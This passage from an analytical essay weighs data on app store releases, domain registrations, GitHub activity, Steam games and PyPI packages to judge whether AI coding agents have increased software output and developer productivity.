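| New iPhone apps | 235,800 in the first quarter of 2026, up 84% on a year earlier | The Information, 2026 |
| New Google Play apps | About 42,000 a month in January 2025, about 60,000 by mid-2026 | Demirer and colleagues, May 2026 |
| All registered domain names | 386.9 million in the last quarter of 2025, up 6.2% | Pootlepress, 2026 |
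| New public GitHub repositories | Above their 2019–2024 trend since early 2025 | Demirer and colleagues, May 2026 |
| New Steam games | 18,532 in 2024, up 32%; about 21,450 in 2025, up 16% | *Is building games faster really better?*, 2026 |

### Phone apps

Appfigures published its count of 557,000 on 5 December. If the count ran only to that date, the same pace would have brought the full year to about 600,000, roughly Sensor Tower's estimate.

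The rise then accelerated. The Star's *‘Vibecoded’ apps are flooding the App Store. Is that good for Apple?* (2026), a syndicated New York Times article, cites Sensor Tower's figure of about 560,000 new apps in the first half of 2026, double that of a year earlier. Subtracting the first quarter leaves about 324,000 for the second, or 108,000 a month. For scale, Apple's *2025 App Store Transparency Report* puts the whole store at 2.17 million apps. Apple also reviewed 9.1 million submissions, but most of those must have been updates or repeat attempts rather than new apps.

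MacStories' *App Store Chaos* warns that Sensor Tower extrapolates from incomplete data, but other counts agree with Sensor Tower's. Tech Edition's *App store growth surges as AI tools fuel new wave* (2026) reports that Appfigures found an 80% rise in iPhone releases in the first quarter of 2026, and Demirer and colleagues counted about 100,000 new iPhone apps a month by April. All three counts could be somewhat wrong about the number of releases, but they are unlikely to all be wrong that releases rose sharply.

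AI is the obvious explanation, mostly because of the timing. MacStories' *Coding Agents Are Reshaping the App Store* (2026) points out that releases surged at the end of 2025, just as Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5, which made coding agents much more popular. Ariel adds two other causes: small developers had learned to find users through TikTok, and subscriptions had made small apps profitable. Those changes probably helped, but they were gradual and don't easily explain a doubling within a year.

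An app boom can happen without AI, however. Sensor Tower counted about 890,000 app releases in 2016, well above its figure for 2025, and people wrote all of them without coding agents. Those developers expected to make money, and when that hope faded, releases fell by about half. Some of the people now publishing apps may likewise be drawn by talk of easy profits.

On Google Play, by contrast, developers were adding more than 120,000 apps a month in mid-2020, and the number fell steadily until January 2025. It has since recovered to only about half of the 2020 level. Demirer and colleagues caution that Google removes many more apps than the other stores do, which makes this series harder to interpret.

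### Websites and code

The total number of domain names rose by only 6.2%, while Pootlepress reads the Financial Times chart as showing 35% more new websites. Both figures can be right, because the total includes names that people have renewed for decades, and even a large jump in new registrations raises it slowly. Neither figure measures software well, since people also register names to resell or reserve for later. The number of names ending in .ai, .io and .app grew by nearly 30%, which could partly reflect enthusiasm for starting AI businesses.

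The GitHub evidence is stronger. Demirer and colleagues plotted the number of new public repositories each month from 2019 and found a steady rise that steepened around early 2025. This conflicts with the December 2025 Hacker News comment that agreed with Judge that the number was flat. The monthly series deserves more weight than the comment, so Judge was probably wrong about GitHub too, although the acceleration had only just begun when most of his data ended.

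By counting only public repositories, Judge also left out private ones, which were growing faster. According to GitHub's *Octoverse* (2025), the number of private repositories grew by 33% that year and the number of public ones by 19%. Users created 121 million repositories in all, a record.

In April 2026 GitHub's chief operating officer, Kyle Daigle, announced a much larger increase. Users had made 1 billion commits in all of 2025 and were now making 275 million a week, a pace of about 14 billion a year. Daring Fireball's *Commits on GitHub Are Up 14× Year-Over-Year* (2026) quotes his post. But an agent can make a commit every few minutes. Daigle also reported that use of GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated tests and other jobs, had risen from 1 billion minutes a week in 2025 to 2.1 billion. If developers had been producing 14 times as much serious software, their testing would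 probably have increased by more than that.

### Steam was already rising

Annual game releases on Steam had been growing by 1,000 to 1,800 before 2024, then jumped by 4,487 in 2024, a year before Judge published. "Flat at best" was therefore a poor description of Steam releases. The jump also came too early to fit the story that coding agents changed everything in 2025.

But this was also before coding agents had spread. The yearly increase shrank to 2,921 games in 2025, and the forum post projects an increase of about 2,670 for 2026. Growth therefore fell from 32% to 16%, and then to a projected 12% or so, whereas one would expect it to rise if agents were the main cause. Other forum members suggested that better tutorials, a weak job market, and the 2023 release of Godot 4, a free program for building games, contributed to the growth.

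Since January 2024, Steam has required developers to disclose AI-generated content. *Three years of AI on Steam* (fragwyz, 2026) checked the store pages of all 53,597 games released between July 2023 and July 2026. Monthly releases with a disclosure rose from about 13 to about 530, while those without one rose from about 1,030 to 1,320. Games with a disclosure account for 60% to 90% of the growth, depending on the period chosen.

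The disclosures mostly concern pictures, though, which weakens the case that AI was the cause. Among games that had sold badly, 72% of disclosures mentioned AI art, images or textures, compared with 57% among successful games. A developer who used AI for one painting and would have released the game anyway gets the same flag as one who could not have made a game without AI. The census therefore shows how widely game makers use AI, but not how much faster it lets them write code.

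### The case of the Python packages

The best evidence for Judge's side came from PyPI, a public collection of packages (reusable pieces of code) for the programming language Python. In *So where are all the AI apps?*, Gallagher and Dimmendaal (2026) found no obvious jump in new packages after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. People kept adding roughly 5,000 to 15,000 a month, apart from some spikes caused by spam and malware.

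Since anyone can upload a trivial package, the two also looked at how often developers updated packages that people use. They took the 15,000 most downloaded packages of December 2025, grouped them by the year they first appeared, and counted releases in each package's first 12 months. The median was 6 releases for packages from 2014, 10 for 2019 and 13 for packages that appeared after ChatGPT. Because the increase had started by 2019, they thought it could just as well come from tools that automate releases.

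They then had an AI model, GPT-5.2, sort the packages by whether they were about AI. Among the more popular half of the sample, recent AI packages had a median of 21 to 26 releases in their first year, against about 10 for the others. Updates to AI packages had surged, with no comparable surge elsewhere. People who build AI tools may be better at using them, or investors may be paying for more work on AI. The second explanation has some support in the sample, where packages about AI made up 13% of those from 2021 and 37% of those from 2024. The data can't show which matters more.

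The size of the effect depends heavily on the method. In a version published nine days earlier, Gallagher and Dimmendaal used only the top 1,500 packages and scaled up the figures for packages that had existed for part of a year. With this method, AI packages appeared to reach about 55 releases a year.

Even the larger sample has a serious flaw as a test of Judge's argument, because it includes only packages with many downloads, and shovelware doesn't attract many. The count of new packages avoids this problem because it covers everything on PyPI. But packages are parts for other programmers to use, and a developer whose AI can write a small function on request has less reason to download or publish a package. Finished apps are a better place to look for Judge's Tetris clones.

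The flat count that Gallagher and Dimmendaal reported on 12 March 2026 didn't last. In April they added a note that developers had created more than 25,000 packages in March, nearly double the figure for March 2025. One month is weak evidence, especially in a series with a history of spam, and they said they were curious whether the rise would continue.

### Does anyone use the new software?

A surge of shovelware would answer Judge's question, but it wouldn't show that AI had made anyone better off. Demand for apps has hardly grown. According to Sensor Tower, iPhone users downloaded 17.6 billion apps in the first half of 2026, 2% more than a year earlier, while the number of new apps doubled.

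But most of those downloads are of older apps. To measure the use of new ones, Demirer and colleagues added up the use that each month's releases got in their first three months. For iPhone apps, they used the number of ratings as a stand-in for downloads. Total use of new apps was roughly stable between 2024 and 2025 on both phone stores. It fell for Chrome browser extensions, as it had been doing before agents arrived. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%. The researchers conclude that the additional apps are mostly not reaching users, either because the apps are poor or because users can't find them.

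The rising share of failures is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because more apps can find a small audience even while the typical new app does worse. If 21% of new apps once reached ten ratings and only 14% do now, the number that reach ten stays the same when releases rise by half and grows by a third when releases double.

Goedecke found something like this in about twenty software marketplaces, plugin directories and game-modding sites. For each, he counted the projects that passed some threshold of use in 2022–24 and in 2025–26. He estimates that the number of modestly successful projects roughly doubled, while the number of the most successful ones, excluding AI tools, showed no real growth. In the directory for NVDA, a screen reader for blind people, the number of new add-ons with more than 1,000 downloads slightly more than doubled, but the number with more than 10,000 did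 not increase. The number of plugins for a home-automation system that reached 100 installations doubled, but the number that reached 1,000 did not increase. Steam games with more than 100 reviews became about 60% more common.

This is compatible with flat total use, because a few popular apps account for most of the total. Suppose a store has one app with a million users and 100 apps with 1,000 users each. Doubling the number of small apps would add only about 9% to total use. That increase would be hard to see in noisy data, but it could matter a lot to the 100,000 people who find a tool that suits them.

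Most new projects still fail. Goedecke estimates that the total number of projects grew around tenfold, so if the number of successful ones only doubled, the success rate fell by four-fifths. Google Play, WordPress plugins and a few other sources did not show the pattern. Goedecke works at GitHub, which sells AI coding tools, and he used AI to collect and analyze much of the data, though he has published it for others to check.

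Marketplace rules also changed between his two periods. Obsidian, a note-taking program, stopped requiring an administrator to review every new plugin, and plugins multiplied. Goedecke adjusted some of his counts for such changes, but the adjustments involve guesswork. He also doesn't know which projects involved AI, because hobbyists who admit to using it often get attacked. Recent projects have had less time to gather users, though, which biases the comparison against them. Goedecke suggests that some of today's small successes may take years to become big ones.

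### Why more releases need not mean faster developers

The number of new apps is the number of people making them times the number each person makes. If twice as many people publish one app each, releases double even though nobody has become faster.

The New York Times interviewed Marco Pérez, a software engineer in Chicago who had never made a mobile app. Using AI, he spent seven weeks on a news reader that 1,300 people downloaded, then about a week on a scrapbooking app that 20,000 downloaded. Both count towards the boom, but they don't show how much AI sped him up, because he had made no earlier app to compare them with. The second probably went faster partly because he had learned from the first. For people who can't program at all, no such comparison is possible, because they could never have finished the job by hand. AI has clearly done something important for them, but Judge was asking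 about working developers.

Commits on GitHub rose by 25% in 2025, but the number of developers rose by 23%, with more than 36 million joining in a year. Commits per developer therefore rose by only about 2%. Newcomers probably commit less than established users, so this average could hide a larger gain among established users. However, no plausible number of new people could account for the fourteenfold rise in the 2026 commit figures.

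To separate a rise in each developer's output from a rise in the number of developers, researchers have to follow the same developers over time, as Demirer and colleagues did. Besides the 30% gain in releases, they estimate that AI tools raised the number of projects a developer worked on by 50%. If everyone already making iPhone apps released 50% more of them, the number of people making apps would still have to grow by a third for total releases to double.
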